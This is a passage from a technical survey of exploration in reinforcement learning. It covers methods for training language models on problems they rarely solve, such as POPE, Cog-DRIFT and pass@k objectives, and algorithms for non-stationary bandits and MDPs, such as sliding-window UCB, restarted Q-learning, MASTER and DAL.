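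Wang and colleagues trace the problem to groups whose rewards hardly differ. Such groups give the model little information about the task, but training usually includes terms that keep the policy random and close to the base model. These terms push equally hard on every question, so they dominate when the rewards are uninformative. Wang and colleagues therefore update the model only on the questions with the most varied rewards. With PPO and a model of three billion parameters, this raised the peak success rate in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 12.9 to 28.9 percent. The benefit disappeared in a navigation game when they made the moves almost entirely random, because luck then caused most of the variation in reward.

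Entropy can also rise and fall repeatedly. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained language models as agents on simulated household tasks and online shopping. Entropy first fell as the models learned the correct format for actions. It then rose sharply, subsided and rose again.

Li and colleagues attribute the cycle to the similarity between successful and failed attempts. Attempts at an agent task share most of their text, and the model represents them in nearly the same way internally, so training that lowers the probability of a failed attempt also lowers the probability of successful ones. The policy spreads out, and the attempts include more repeated sentences and invented product details. More varied attempts interfere less with each other, so the successful ones recover, the policy narrows, and the cycle starts again. They added a training term that pushes the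 internal representations of right and wrong attempts apart. It raised a Qwen model's success rates by only about 3 percent, but a Llama model went from complete collapse to an 80 percent success rate.

### Why added randomness failed on hard problems

Qu and colleagues tested an entropy bonus, the obvious way to restore exploration, on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. Entropy rose sharply early in training and stayed high, but the model solved about as many problems as it did without the bonus. They then loosened the limit on how far one update can raise the probability of rare tokens that led to success. This also increased entropy, but the model didn't solve noticeably more problems. Making individual tokens more random has much the same weakness as pressing the lock's buttons at random, since a solution may need hundreds of tokens to fit together.

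Adding easier problems did not help either. After training on 256 hard problems alone, the model solved 13.6 percent of them in a single attempt. When Qu and colleagues mixed in 1,000 easier problems, that figure fell to 2.2 percent. They attribute this to ray interference, in which training keeps improving the model on problems that already earn reward and this hinders progress on the rest.

### Starting closer to the answer

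POPE gives the model the opening of a human-written solution and has it continue. Qu and colleagues choose the shortest opening from which the base model succeeds at least once. Training is split evenly between problems with these hints and the same problems without them. On the 20-position lock, a hint covering the first twelve presses would raise a random attempt's chance of success from one in a million to one in 256.

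Go-Explore also starts from a promising place, but a language model trained with hints eventually has to get there without them. Qu and colleagues argue that it can because it often revisits earlier steps while continuing a solution, and so also learns what to do from points nearer the beginning. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to the hint. It then did better with hints and worse without them, as their explanation predicts.

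With hints, the 1,000 extra easy problems did little harm, and the model still solved 14.0 percent of the hard ones in a single attempt. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate the full human solutions, it solved only 2.0 percent.

These problems were very hard but not impossible for the base model. A model that fails a problem 128 times in a row probably has a success rate below about 2.3 percent on it, but that rate may not be zero. In a later evaluation, the base model solved 7.4 percent of the problems within 16 attempts, which is why ordinary training could make progress on them.

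*Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) makes hard problems easier. Each problem starts with four possible answers to choose from. Once the model is right at least half the time, it gets the same problem with ten choices, then with part of the answer filled in, such as "1_ _" for 101, and finally in its original form. On problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 64 attempts, offering four choices raised its accuracy to 33.8 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so many of the rewarded attempts may contain poor reasoning. That may be why training on four-choice questions alone brought no gain on other test problems, while training on both four-choice questions and partly filled-in answers did.

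They also found that many "impossible" problems had a wrong answer on record or referred to a missing figure. After filtering, only 958 of 8,922 remained. A system that searches hardest on the problems it never solves will waste much of that effort on flawed ones.

### Rewarding the best of many attempts

Ordinary training maximises the average reward of an attempt. If a program can check the answers, users may only need one success among many attempts, and training can aim for that directly by maximising pass@k. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, derive the resulting advantages for groups of $n$ attempts:

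$$A_{\text{correct}} = (1-p)^n, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -p\,(1-p)^{n-1}$$

With $n = 8$, a correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.004 if the success rate is 50 percent, 0.66 if it is 5 percent and 0.99 if it is 0.1 percent. Problems that eight attempts would solve anyway therefore have little effect on training. This limits how much the policy narrows but does not help produce a first success. On Qu and colleagues' hard problems, pass@k training did worse than ordinary training, and the gap grew as $k$ increased.

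Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, propose an objective closer to the logarithm of the success rate. The connection with pass@k is

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

where $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ attempts all fail. Ordinary RL uses only the term for $k=1$. The full sum takes every number of attempts into account, and it makes a small improvement at a success rate of 0.1 percent worth 500 times as much as the same improvement at 50 percent.

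The best-of-many idea also applies when answers get a score and the user wants a single excellent one, such as the fastest program for a task. Suppose one policy always scores 7, and another usually scores 5 but scores 10 once in 100 attempts. The first policy has the higher average reward, but over 500 attempts the second has a 99 percent chance of scoring 10 at least once. Picking out that answer requires a reliable scorer, because a majority vote would discard it.

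Poly-EPO rewards sets of attempts for being both correct and varied. A second language model sorts the attempts by strategy, and each set's score is

$$f = \text{average reward} \times \frac{\text{number of different strategies}}{\text{number of attempts}}$$

If three of the four attempts in a set are correct and all four use the same method, the set's score is 0.75 × 1/4 = 0.19. If the failed attempt had used a new method, the score would be 0.75 × 2/4 = 0.38. An attempt's advantage is the average advantage of the sets that contain it, so a failed attempt can earn credit for trying something different. Orney and colleagues also tested a version of the classical novelty bonus, which is added to the reward separately. That bonus kept the number of successful strategies roughly constant during training, while Poly-EPO increased it. But if every attempt fails, the average reward is zero, so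 every set scores zero however varied the attempts are.

### More attempts, or more use of each success

In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that rewarding only the final outcome is enough if the model makes enough attempts. Their method, CANOPY, uses groups of 32 attempts per task instead of the usual eight or fewer. For a task with a 5 percent success rate, going from eight attempts to 32 raises the chance of at least one success from 34 to 81 percent. They trained a model on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate everyday applications, and kept the hardest tasks, which earlier researchers had dropped as harmful to training.

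They then retrained the model, changing one setting at a time. Using groups of eight lowered the result by 16.4 percentage points, although that version also made only a quarter as many attempts in total. Leaving out the hardest tasks lowered it by 6.0 points, and giving partial credit for passing some of the tests lowered it by 1.8. Removing the penalty for moving away from the base model lowered it by 7.0 points, and entropy collapsed late in training. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be noise.

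CANOPY's largest drop, 17.4 points, came from splitting each batch of attempts into two updates, so that the second used attempts from a slightly older policy. Yet Qin, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, deliberately reuse old attempts. Their method, SPEAR, stores successful attempts and trains on them again, so a success that took 1,000 attempts to find can contribute more than once. It encourages frequent tool use early in training and relies more on imitating its own successes later, with controls to keep entropy from collapsing or growing out of control. The two results are compatible because SPEAR selects successful attempts for reuse, whereas CANOPY's altered version used every attempt once, successful or not, and half of them one update late.

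| Method | Model and training tasks | Main result | Source of the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, Qu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct; 256 hard mathematics problems | 42.5 percent solved within 16 attempts (32.9 without hints) | opening of a human solution |
| Cog-DRIFT, Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama3.2-3B; 958 hard mathematics problems | from 0 to 10.1 and 8.6 percent in one attempt (6.4 and 0 with GRPO) | answer choices and partial answers |
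| Poly-EPO, Orney and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base; about 53,000 mathematics problems | pass@k up to 20 percent higher | the model's own attempts |
| SPEAR, Qin and colleagues | household and shopping tasks | success rates up to 16.1 and 20.7 percent above GRPO | the model's own attempts, then reuse |
| CANOPY, Pu and colleagues | Qwen3-14B; 90 AppWorld tasks | average success from 32.4 to 83.2 percent on the standard test | more attempts per task |

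The table can't be used to rank the methods because their tasks differ too much. If a model fails a problem in thousands of attempts, only POPE and Cog-DRIFT offer a way to start. POPE takes hints from a known solution, and Cog-DRIFT lists the known answer among several choices, so neither can be used on an open research problem, where nobody has either.

### Can training go beyond the base model's reach?

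In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that RLVR models beat their base models when each had one attempt, but often did no better, or did worse, when both had many. They concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) states that training has expanded what a model can solve only if the trained model solves problems that the base model fails with the same large number of attempts.

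Other researchers replied that models can pass this test after longer or better-designed training. Chen and colleagues point out that the result also depends on $k$, because even a random text generator would produce the correct answer with enough attempts. A base model that solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts can in principle write the solution, but it has only a 0.3 percent chance of doing so within 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to nearly 100 percent.

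There is good evidence that ordinary RLVR can narrow the range of problems a model can solve. In Orney and colleagues' tests, the base model overtook the GRPO model at 32 attempts per problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (July 2026) reports that the losses occur on problems the base model solves only occasionally. However, narrowing is not inevitable. In Plyusov and colleagues' experiment, GRPO with groups of two improved both pass@1 and pass@256.

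The evidence that training lets models solve problems the base model cannot is weaker. Pu and colleagues' trained model solved 86.9 percent of the standard AppWorld test tasks in one attempt, while the base model solved 58.9 percent in four. The gap is large, but four attempts are too few to show how many tasks the base model could eventually solve. Chen and colleagues tested up to 128 attempts. At 128, Cog-DRIFT beat the base model by 3.3 percentage points, or one problem, on each of two 30-problem mathematics competitions, and by 2.0 points, or four problems, on a 198-problem science test.

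## How should an agent explore when the environment keeps changing?

The best route across a town may change over time, unlike the correct answer to a mathematics problem. Suppose the delivery robot has settled on the canal path, which has an on-time rate of 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the high street. The council then builds a cycle lane that raises the high street's rate to 0.95. If the robot keeps to the canal, it delivers 15 more parcels late per hundred trips than it would on the high street, and it cannot tell this from its data.

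An environment is non-stationary if its rewards or transitions change over time. Some changes are abrupt, such as a road closing, and the time when one happens is called a change point. Others are gradual, such as wear on a road surface. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, give as examples a radio user looking for a free channel and a website choosing news stories for its visitors.

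The variation budget measures both kinds of change on one scale. For a bandit problem, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, define it as a limit $V$ on the total movement of the average rewards:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_a \bigl|\mu_{t+1}(a) - \mu_t(a)\bigr| \le V$$

where $\mu_t(a)$ is the average reward of action $a$ at time $t$. If the canal's success rate drops from 0.8 to 0.4 overnight, this uses 0.4 of the budget. A decline of 0.001 a day for 400 days uses the same amount.

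For a bandit problem, dynamic regret is

$$R_{\text{dyn}}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Bigl(\max_a \mu_t(a) - \mu_t(a_t)\Bigr)$$

Suppose the canal succeeds with probability 0.8 in summer and 0.4 in winter, and the high street with probability 0.4 in summer and 0.8 in winter. Over a year of 1,000 trips, a robot that always takes the canal has no ordinary regret, because no single route would have done better. Its dynamic regret is 200 parcels, because on each of the 500 winter trips it delivers an average of 0.4 fewer parcels than it would have by the high street.

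### Why improvements go unnoticed

An agent keeps testing the action it prefers but not the ones it has rejected, so it notices declines and misses improvements.

Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* tested both cases in mazes. Its agent, Dyna-Q, records where each action led and what reward it brought. After every real step, it also takes ten simulated steps in this model and learns from them. In the first maze, a barrier blocked the short path after 1,000 steps and a longer path opened elsewhere. Dyna-Q ran into the barrier, corrected its model and reliably found the other path after about 800 steps.

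The second maze had only a long path at first. After 3,000 steps a shortcut opened, and the long path stayed open. Dyna-Q never found the shortcut. Its model still had a wall where the shortcut had opened, so more planning made the agent less likely to go and look, according to the textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*. Occasional random actions helped little because the agent would have needed many in a row to reach the gap.

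Sutton's remedy, Dyna-Q+, adds a bonus for actions that the agent hasn't tried for a long time. It learns as if the reward were

$$r + \kappa\sqrt{\tau(s,a)}$$

where $\tau(s,a)$ is the number of steps since the agent last took action $a$ in state $s$, and $\kappa$ is a small constant. As in UCBVI, planning carries the bonus back to earlier states, so the agent will make a long trip to test a single old assumption. Dyna-Q+ was the only agent in the experiment that found the shortcut.

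In a simple choice between two routes, the bonus means the robot never stops retrying the one that looks worse, but it retries less often when the gap is larger. With $\kappa = 0.01$, it retries a route that looks 0.2 worse after about $(0.2/0.01)^2 = 400$ trips, and one that looks 0.4 worse after about 1,600.

Because of this extra exploration, Dyna-Q+ earned slightly less than Dyna-Q after both had learned the long path but before anything changed, and Sutton notes that it will eventually do worse in a static environment. He suggests adjusting $\kappa$ to how changeable the environment is, but doesn't do this in his experiments. In *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, Dayan and Sejnowski later derived exploration bonuses from a statistical model of the agent's uncertainty and compared the result with Sutton's system in mazes with movable barriers.

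### How old data slow an agent down

An agent that keeps retrying an action can still be slow to respond to a change if it averages each new result with a long history of old ones. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0 for the first 1,000 rounds and 1 from then on. An epsilon-greedy agent with $\epsilon = 0.1$ tries the second action in 5 percent of rounds, so it has seen about 50 zeros by the time the reward changes. It needs about 50 ones to bring the average above 0.5, which takes another 1,000 rounds. A larger $\epsilon$ doesn't shorten the delay, because the agent would also have seen more zeros before the change.

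*Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) uses this example to prove that epsilon-greedy can lose at least $T/8$ over $T$ rounds, whatever the value of $\epsilon$, even if the environment changes only once.

UCB can do worse. In an example with two actions and a million rounds, both actions pay nothing for the first 32,000 rounds. The agent tries each of them 16,000 times, so both confidence radii become small. Then the first action starts to pay 1 and the second 0.042. With probability one half, the agent tries the second action next. That action's average reward then rises by more than its confidence radius shrinks, which gives it the higher score. The agent takes it for all of the remaining 968,000 rounds, because the first action's score can't change unless the agent tries it again.

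Even a change for the worse can take a long time to detect. If the robot has made 1,000 canal trips with a success rate of 0.8 and the rate falls to 0.3, it needs 667 more trips before the canal's overall average drops to the high street's 0.6. If it averages only its last 100 canal trips, it needs about 40.

### Three ways to forget

Discounting gives older results less weight. A result from $k$ rounds ago counts $\lambda^k$ times as much as a new one, where $\lambda$ is slightly below 1. With $\lambda = 0.99$, a result from 100 rounds ago has a weight of 0.37, and one from 500 rounds ago has a weight of 0.007.

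A sliding window drops everything older than $w$ rounds. Sliding-window UCB, which Garivier and Moulines introduced, takes the action with the highest value of

$$\bar\mu_w(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln w}{n_w(a)}}$$

where $\bar\mu_w(a)$ is the average reward of $a$ within the window and $n_w(a)$ is the number of times the agent took it there. This is the version that Mendelson and Tadmor analyse. Forgetting also makes the agent explore. With $w = 1{,}000$, an action with 100 trials in the window has a bonus of 0.37. As those trials drop out of the window and only ten remain, the bonus rises to 1.18, which will usually be enough for the agent to try the action again.

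The third way is to restart the whole algorithm on a schedule. Besbes and colleagues do this with Exp3, which gives each action a weight, raises the weight when the action earns a reward, and chooses actions roughly in proportion to their weights. It always makes some of its choices uniformly at random. Each restart resets all the weights to 1.

*A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) describes experiments in which sliding windows did slightly better than discounting on changing problems, and both did far better than ordinary UCB. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues added some epsilon-greedy exploration to the sliding-window bandit in Agent57.

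### How long should the memory be?

A short memory gives noisy estimates and a long one gives outdated estimates. An average of $w$ results is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{w}$, so the agent may choose an action that is worse than the best by about that much. The rewards move by $V/T$ per step on average, so over $w$ steps they move by about $wV/T$. Ignoring constants, the loss per step is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{w}} + \frac{wV}{T}$$

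The first term falls as $w$ grows and the second rises. They are equal when $w^{3/2} = T/V$, which gives

$$w \approx \left(\frac{T}{V}\right)^{2/3}, \qquad R_{\text{dyn}}(T) \approx T \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{w}} = V^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

For a million steps and a variation budget of 1, the best memory is about 10,000 steps:

| Memory $w$ | Loss from noise | Loss from outdated data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
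| 100 | 100,000 | 100 | 100,100 |
| 1,000 | 31,600 | 1,000 | 32,600 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 3,200 | 100,000 | 103,200 |

In a stationary problem, the agent can keep all its data. Its worst-case regret then grows as $\sqrt{T}$, which is 1,000 over a million steps. If the actions differ clearly, regret grows only as $\ln T$, or about 14. A total change of 1 over the same period therefore raises the worst-case loss by a factor of ten or more. If the total change is 8 instead of 1, the best memory shrinks to 2,500 steps and the regret doubles. If the total change grows in proportion to $T$, so does the regret, and the average loss per step does not approach zero however long the agent learns.

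Besbes and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. With $K$ actions, every algorithm has dynamic regret of at least

$$C\,(KV)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

on some problem within the budget, where $C$ is a constant. Their proof divides the million steps into 100 batches of 10,000. In each batch, one randomly chosen action pays 0.51 on average and the others pay 0.50. A gap of 0.01 takes on the order of $1/0.01^2 = 10{,}000$ trials to detect, so the batch is over by the time the agent could have found the better action. The agent loses about 0.01 per step throughout, or around 10,000 in total. Each new batch moves the averages by at most 0.01, so 100 batches stay within the budget of 1.

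Exp3 with scheduled restarts matches this bound up to a factor that depends only on the number of actions. For two actions, the formula gives one restart about every 11,150 steps. In simulations with two actions, a fixed budget of 3 and up to 40,000 steps, Besbes and colleagues measured regret that grew as $T^{0.70}$, close to the predicted $T^{0.67}$.

### When changes are few and abrupt

The worst case for a given budget consists of many small changes. If the environment changes only a few times, however sharply, the agent can learn during the long stable periods between changes. Garivier and Moulines show that regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is the best possible in this case. Exp3.S, a variant of Exp3, achieves this up to a logarithmic factor if its designer knows the number of changes in advance.

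They also prove that an algorithm with logarithmic regret on stationary problems, the best rate possible there, can't have regret much below $T/\ln T$ once the environment can change. Such an algorithm tries an inferior action only about $\ln T$ times in $T$ rounds, so it can go a long time without noticing that the action has improved.

Sliding-window UCB doesn't achieve $\sqrt{T}$ regret either. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that for every window length, its worst-case regret grows at least as fast as $T^{2/3}$, even when the environment changes at most once. With a short window, the agent keeps discarding the evidence that distinguishes two nearly equal actions, so it has to keep trying the worse one. If the window is long, a single change can make the agent keep choosing the wrong action until the old data leave the window.

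This difference matters less in practice than the exponents suggest. For two actions, a million rounds and one change, Mendelson and Tadmor's bound shows only that sliding-window UCB can lose about 1,500, while EXP3.S is guaranteed to lose no more than about 15,000. The two bounds prove a difference between the algorithms only after the agent has run for more than a trillion rounds.

### When actions also change the situation

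In an MDP, the transitions can change as well as the rewards. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, use one budget for each:

$$B_r = \sum_{t} \max_{s,a} \bigl|r_{t+1}(s,a) - r_t(s,a)\bigr|, \qquad B_p = \sum_{t} \max_{s,a} \sum_{s'} \bigl|P_{t+1}(s,a,s') - P_t(s,a,s')\bigr|$$

Their dynamic regret compares the agent's reward at each step with the best long-run average it could earn if that step's conditions lasted forever.

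Cheung and colleagues show that the obvious approach, running the optimistic planner UCRL2 on a sliding window of recent data, can go badly wrong. Their example can be pictured as two bridges over a river. Exactly one bridge is open at any time, and from time to time they swap. A robot that picks the open bridge crosses in one step.

Suppose the lower bridge is open and the upper one closed for the first 100 steps, and the robot, on the north bank, keeps trying the upper one. The bridges then swap, and its next attempt takes it south. There it tries the lower bridge, now closed, 99 times. The bridges swap again just as the robot switches to the upper one, and its next 100 attempts fail. After a third swap, its next attempt takes it back to the north bank, where it tries the closed lower bridge another 99 times.

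The robot has made 400 attempts and crossed twice. From each bank, the upper bridge worked once in 101 attempts and the lower bridge never worked, so the robot's model gives an average crossing time of 101 steps. The true crossing time was always 1 step. Each observation was accurate, but combining them produced a model that was never correct.

Optimism doesn't correct this if the robot has a lot of data, because the confidence margins shrink as observations accumulate. If the same pattern holds over a window of four million steps in a run of 100 million, even the most favourable model within the margins has a crossing time of about 80 steps. A planner using this model may never go after a reward on the other bank. UCRL2's regret bound also grows with the diameter, the longest average travel time between two states, and the model's diameter here is far too large.

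Cheung and colleagues therefore widen the margin around the estimated transition probabilities by a constant, $\eta$, that doesn't shrink with more data:

$$\sum_{s'} \bigl|P(s,a,s') - \hat P(s,a,s')\bigr| \le \text{usual margin} + \eta$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the planner may always assume that a bridge works at least one time in 20. If the widened margin includes the current transitions, the planner can choose a realistic model, and the usual argument for optimism applies. If it excludes them, the transitions must have changed by more than about $\eta$ within the window. The budget allows this only about $B_p/\eta$ times, and the agent loses at most about one window of $W$ steps each time. In the bridge example, the three swaps use 6 units of the budget, so the robot can't be misled in this way for long.

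The extra optimism also has a price, because it makes the planner chase possibilities that don't exist. The two costs add up to roughly

$$\frac{B_p W}{\eta} + D\,T\,\eta$$

where $D$ is the largest diameter the environment has at any time. Cheung and colleagues set $\eta = \sqrt{B_p W/T}$ and obtain regret that grows as $T^{3/4}$, with the window $W$ proportional to $\sqrt{T/(B_r+B_p)}$.

The agent doesn't need the wider margin if it can always get from any state to any other in one step with some minimum probability. The estimated diameter then stays small, and regret grows only as $T^{2/3}$. Cheung and colleagues give the example of a shop that can fill its shelves overnight and whose daily demand could be any amount up to its capacity.

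### Learning how much to forget

The formulas for $W$ and $\eta$ require the budgets, which an engineer rarely knows. Cheung and colleagues therefore let a bandit algorithm choose the settings. Their method, bandit-over-reinforcement-learning (BORL), divides time into blocks. Before each block, the bandit picks a window length and a value of $\eta$ from a fixed list, and the planner restarts with them. The bandit then uses the total reward from the block to evaluate that choice.

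BORL has essentially the same guarantee as the planner with known budgets, but it needs a great many steps. For an MDP with 20 states, two actions and a million steps, its formulas give blocks of about 31,000 steps and a list of 88 settings. That makes only 32 blocks, too few for the bandit to try every setting once.

### Restarted Q-learning

Q-learning does not estimate transition probabilities. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adapts it to changing environments with an algorithm called RestartQ-UCB. At the start of each period, the algorithm sets every action value to the highest return still possible in the episode and erases all counts. The agent then has to test its options again, including those it had rejected. In the original version, an extra bonus accounts for changes within the period.

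Its regret grows as $T^{2/3}$, and Mao and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches this up to logarithmic terms and a factor of $H^{1/3}$, where $H$ is the length of an episode. A second version restarts on two levels so that it can work without knowing the budget, but this adds a term of order $T^{3/4}$ to the regret. According to Mao and colleagues, a method by Wei and Luo keeps the $T^{2/3}$ rate without knowing the budget, but has to maintain many copies of the learner and switch between them.

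Restarting everything on a schedule is wasteful because the agent discards knowledge that is still correct, often when nothing has changed. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) tests three improvements.

A partial restart raises each action value by only as much as the budgets allow the true value to have changed. In a five-step task with rewards of at most 1, a full restart sets the value of an action at the first step to 5. If the agent had learned a value of 0.1 and the budgets allow a change of 0.2, a partial restart sets it to 0.3. The agent then needs far fewer trials than after a full restart to rule out a bad action again.

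An agent using adaptive restarts restarts only when it expects to gain from doing so. It compares its recent reward with its best past reward and its reward while first learning. Suppose it now earns 60 points per period, once earned 100, and earned 20 in its learning period. With ten periods left, it would expect 600 points from carrying on and 20 + 9 × 100 = 920 from restarting, so it restarts. With one period left, it would expect 60 points from carrying on and 20 from restarting, so it carries on.

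A selective restart changes only action values along the path that led the agent to a particular state. Nonaka and colleagues combined this with a different version of Q-learning that explores using a form of posterior sampling.

| Method | Test environment | Reduction in dynamic regret against RestartQ-UCB |
|---|---|---|
| Partial and adaptive restarts | random MDPs that change over time | 74 percent |
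| Partial and adaptive restarts | combination lock with abrupt changes | 45 percent |
| Selective restarts | combination lock with abrupt changes | 91 percent |

The tests were small, with five-step episodes, five actions and five repetitions of each run. The 91 percent reflects the different learning algorithm as well as the restarts. Regret under selective restarts began to build up again later in the runs. RestartQ-UCB worked best with its exploration bonuses set to zero, but then its guarantee no longer applies and its only source of optimism is the high starting values.

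Partial restarts still need the budgets. Adaptive restarts don't, but they respond only to the agent's own reward, so they miss any change that doesn't reduce it, as Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge. When the high street gets its cycle lane, the robot on the canal path earns as much reward as before, so it doesn't restart. Scheduled restarts or probing (scheduled trials of actions that look inferior) would eventually send it back to the high street.

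## How can an agent detect a change in something it has stopped trying?

A robot with a good learning algorithm rarely retries a route it has rejected. Suppose the robot uses the UCB rule for 100,000 trips, and its probability of arriving on time is 0.8 by the canal and 0.6 by the high street. If its observed averages stay close to these rates, it takes the high street about 500 times, but fewer than 30 of those trips are in the second half. This is efficient as long as nothing changes. If the council opens the cycle lane halfway through, the robot may make another thousand trips before it next tries the high street.

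Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, split the loss at each step into two parts:

$$f^* - R = \bigl(f^* - \tilde f\bigr) + \bigl(\tilde f - R\bigr)$$

Here $f^*$ is the best average reward now available, $\tilde f$ is the agent's optimistic estimate of it and $R$ is the reward the agent receives. The agent knows $\tilde f$ and $R$, so it can check the second part. If the canal path floods, the agent's rewards fall below $\tilde f$. But the agent doesn't know $f^*$. When the high street improves, $f^*$ rises from 0.8 to 0.95, but $\tilde f$ stays just above 0.8 and nothing the agent measures changes.

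### The price of probing

The direct remedy is probing. Suppose the agent spends a share $\alpha$ of $T$ steps on probes, the environment changes $N$ times, and a wrong choice loses at most 1. The probes then cost at most $\alpha T$. If one probe is enough to reveal a change, the agent finds each change after about $1/\alpha$ steps, so the delays cost about $N/\alpha$. The total is

$$\alpha T + \frac{N}{\alpha}$$

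The first term rises with $\alpha$ and the second falls. Their total is lowest when the two are equal, at $\alpha = \sqrt{N/T}$, where it is $2\sqrt{NT}$. With ten changes in 100,000 steps, the agent should probe on 1 percent of steps, which gives a total of about 2,000. Probing ten times as often or a tenth as often raises the total to 10,100.

One probe is rarely enough, because a single late or punctual parcel is weak evidence about a route. If the agent needs $m$ probes to detect a change, the best share becomes $\sqrt{mN/T}$ and the loss becomes $2\sqrt{mNT}$. The agent also needs to know $N$ to choose $\alpha$.

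### MASTER: fresh learners on several time scales

Wei and Luo designed a method called MASTER that works without being given the number of changes or the variation budget. It runs many copies of an ordinary algorithm such as UCB. Each new copy starts with no data, so it tries every action again.

MASTER works in blocks of $2^n$ steps. One copy of the algorithm covers the whole block. MASTER also divides the block into intervals of each shorter length, $2^m$, and starts a fresh copy in each interval with probability $\rho(2^n)/\rho(2^m)$. The function $\rho(t)$ is a bound on the algorithm's average regret over $t$ steps, usually proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$. With that bound, the probability in a block of 16 steps is 0.71 for each interval of eight steps, 0.5 for each interval of four, and 0.25 for each single step. When several copies overlap, only the one with the shortest interval acts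 and learns, and the others pause. Short copies can find large changes quickly, but small changes take longer to detect and so require longer copies.

Two tests decide when to restart:

- The improvement test runs whenever a copy finishes. It compares the average reward during that copy's interval with the lowest optimistic estimate so far in the block. If the old copy estimated that no route could beat 0.82, and a fresh copy averages well above that, the town must have changed.
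- The shortfall test runs after every step. It checks whether the rewards since the start of the block have fallen too far below the optimistic estimates.

If either test indicates a change, MASTER discards all its copies and restarts with a block of one step. Wei and Luo derived a regret bound of order $\sqrt{NT}$ or $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, whichever is smaller, where $V$ is the variation budget.

### The case against MASTER

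Wei and Luo's paper contained no experiments. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, worked out when the tests can fire. For the improvement test, a copy that ran for $2^m$ steps must beat the old estimate by at least

$$54\,(\log_2 T + 1)\,\ln(T/\delta)\,\rho(2^m)$$

where $\delta$ is the probability of error that the designer accepts. In a run of 100,000 steps, this margin is at least 34.6 even for a copy that lasts the whole run. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no copy can beat the estimate by more than 1.

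Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that a run must last at least 1.24 billion steps before both tests can fire. The shortfall test's margin is one third as large, so by the same calculation it could fire once a run reaches about 80 million steps. Both figures assume the most favourable conditions. With the constants that Wei and Luo propose for a two-action bandit, the required length rises to 143 billion steps.

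The regret bound has a similar problem. For 100,000 steps, it is at least 267 million, but an agent can't lose more than 100,000 in that time. The bound stays above the worst possible loss until about $4 \times 10^{14}$ steps, which would take more than 12,000 years at a thousand steps per second.

The simulation results matched the calculation. On bandits with five actions and 100,000 steps, MASTER declared no changes in 4,000 runs of each setting. On one set of problems, its regret closely matched that of an algorithm that restarted at random on 5 percent of steps. A method with a likelihood-ratio detector, explained below, declared an average of 8.3 changes when there were ten and each moved some of the success rates by 0.1 to 0.4. It declared an average of only 1.2 when each change made the worst action the best by a margin of 0.005 to 0.05.

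In April 2026 the same researchers reported an error in the proof. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, trace it to a lemma about the random schedule. MASTER uses independent random draws to decide when to start its copies. The proof needs the probability that a copy starts at a particular time, given that the block is still running. But the copies that have already started affect whether a test ends the block early, so given that the block is still running, the draws no longer have their original probabilities and are no longer independent.

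Gerogiannis and colleagues doubt that the error is easy to fix. It invalidates the proof of MASTER's regret bound, but the bound may still be true. The critics also develop the main rival methods, though readers can check the arithmetic about the tests.

### Likelihood-ratio detection in DAL

*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents DAL, a method that tests for changes in the rewards themselves. DAL combines any stationary bandit algorithm with a schedule of probes and a change detector.

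Before learning starts, the designer picks a covering set, which is a group of actions chosen so that any change of interest alters the average result of at least one of them. If the actions are unrelated, the set has to include all of them. If rewards depend linearly on ten features, ten suitable actions can cover a hundred actions. If the agent picks three items out of twelve at a time and observes the result of each item it picks, four choices are enough to cover all twelve. If it observes only the total, covering every item isn't enough, because one item in a choice may improve by as much as another declines, which leaves the total unchanged.

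DAL then repeats the following cycle:

1. The agent tries each action in the covering set once and adds the result to that action's history.
2. After each probe, the detector tests the updated history for a change.
3. If it finds one, DAL resets the learner, erases all the histories and starts a new cycle.
4. Otherwise, the learner chooses the actions for the rest of the cycle.

The main detector is the generalized likelihood-ratio test. It asks whether two averages, one before some moment and one after it, explain a history of $n$ results much better than a single average does. Because the moment is unknown, the test tries every possible split $k$ and takes the largest value of

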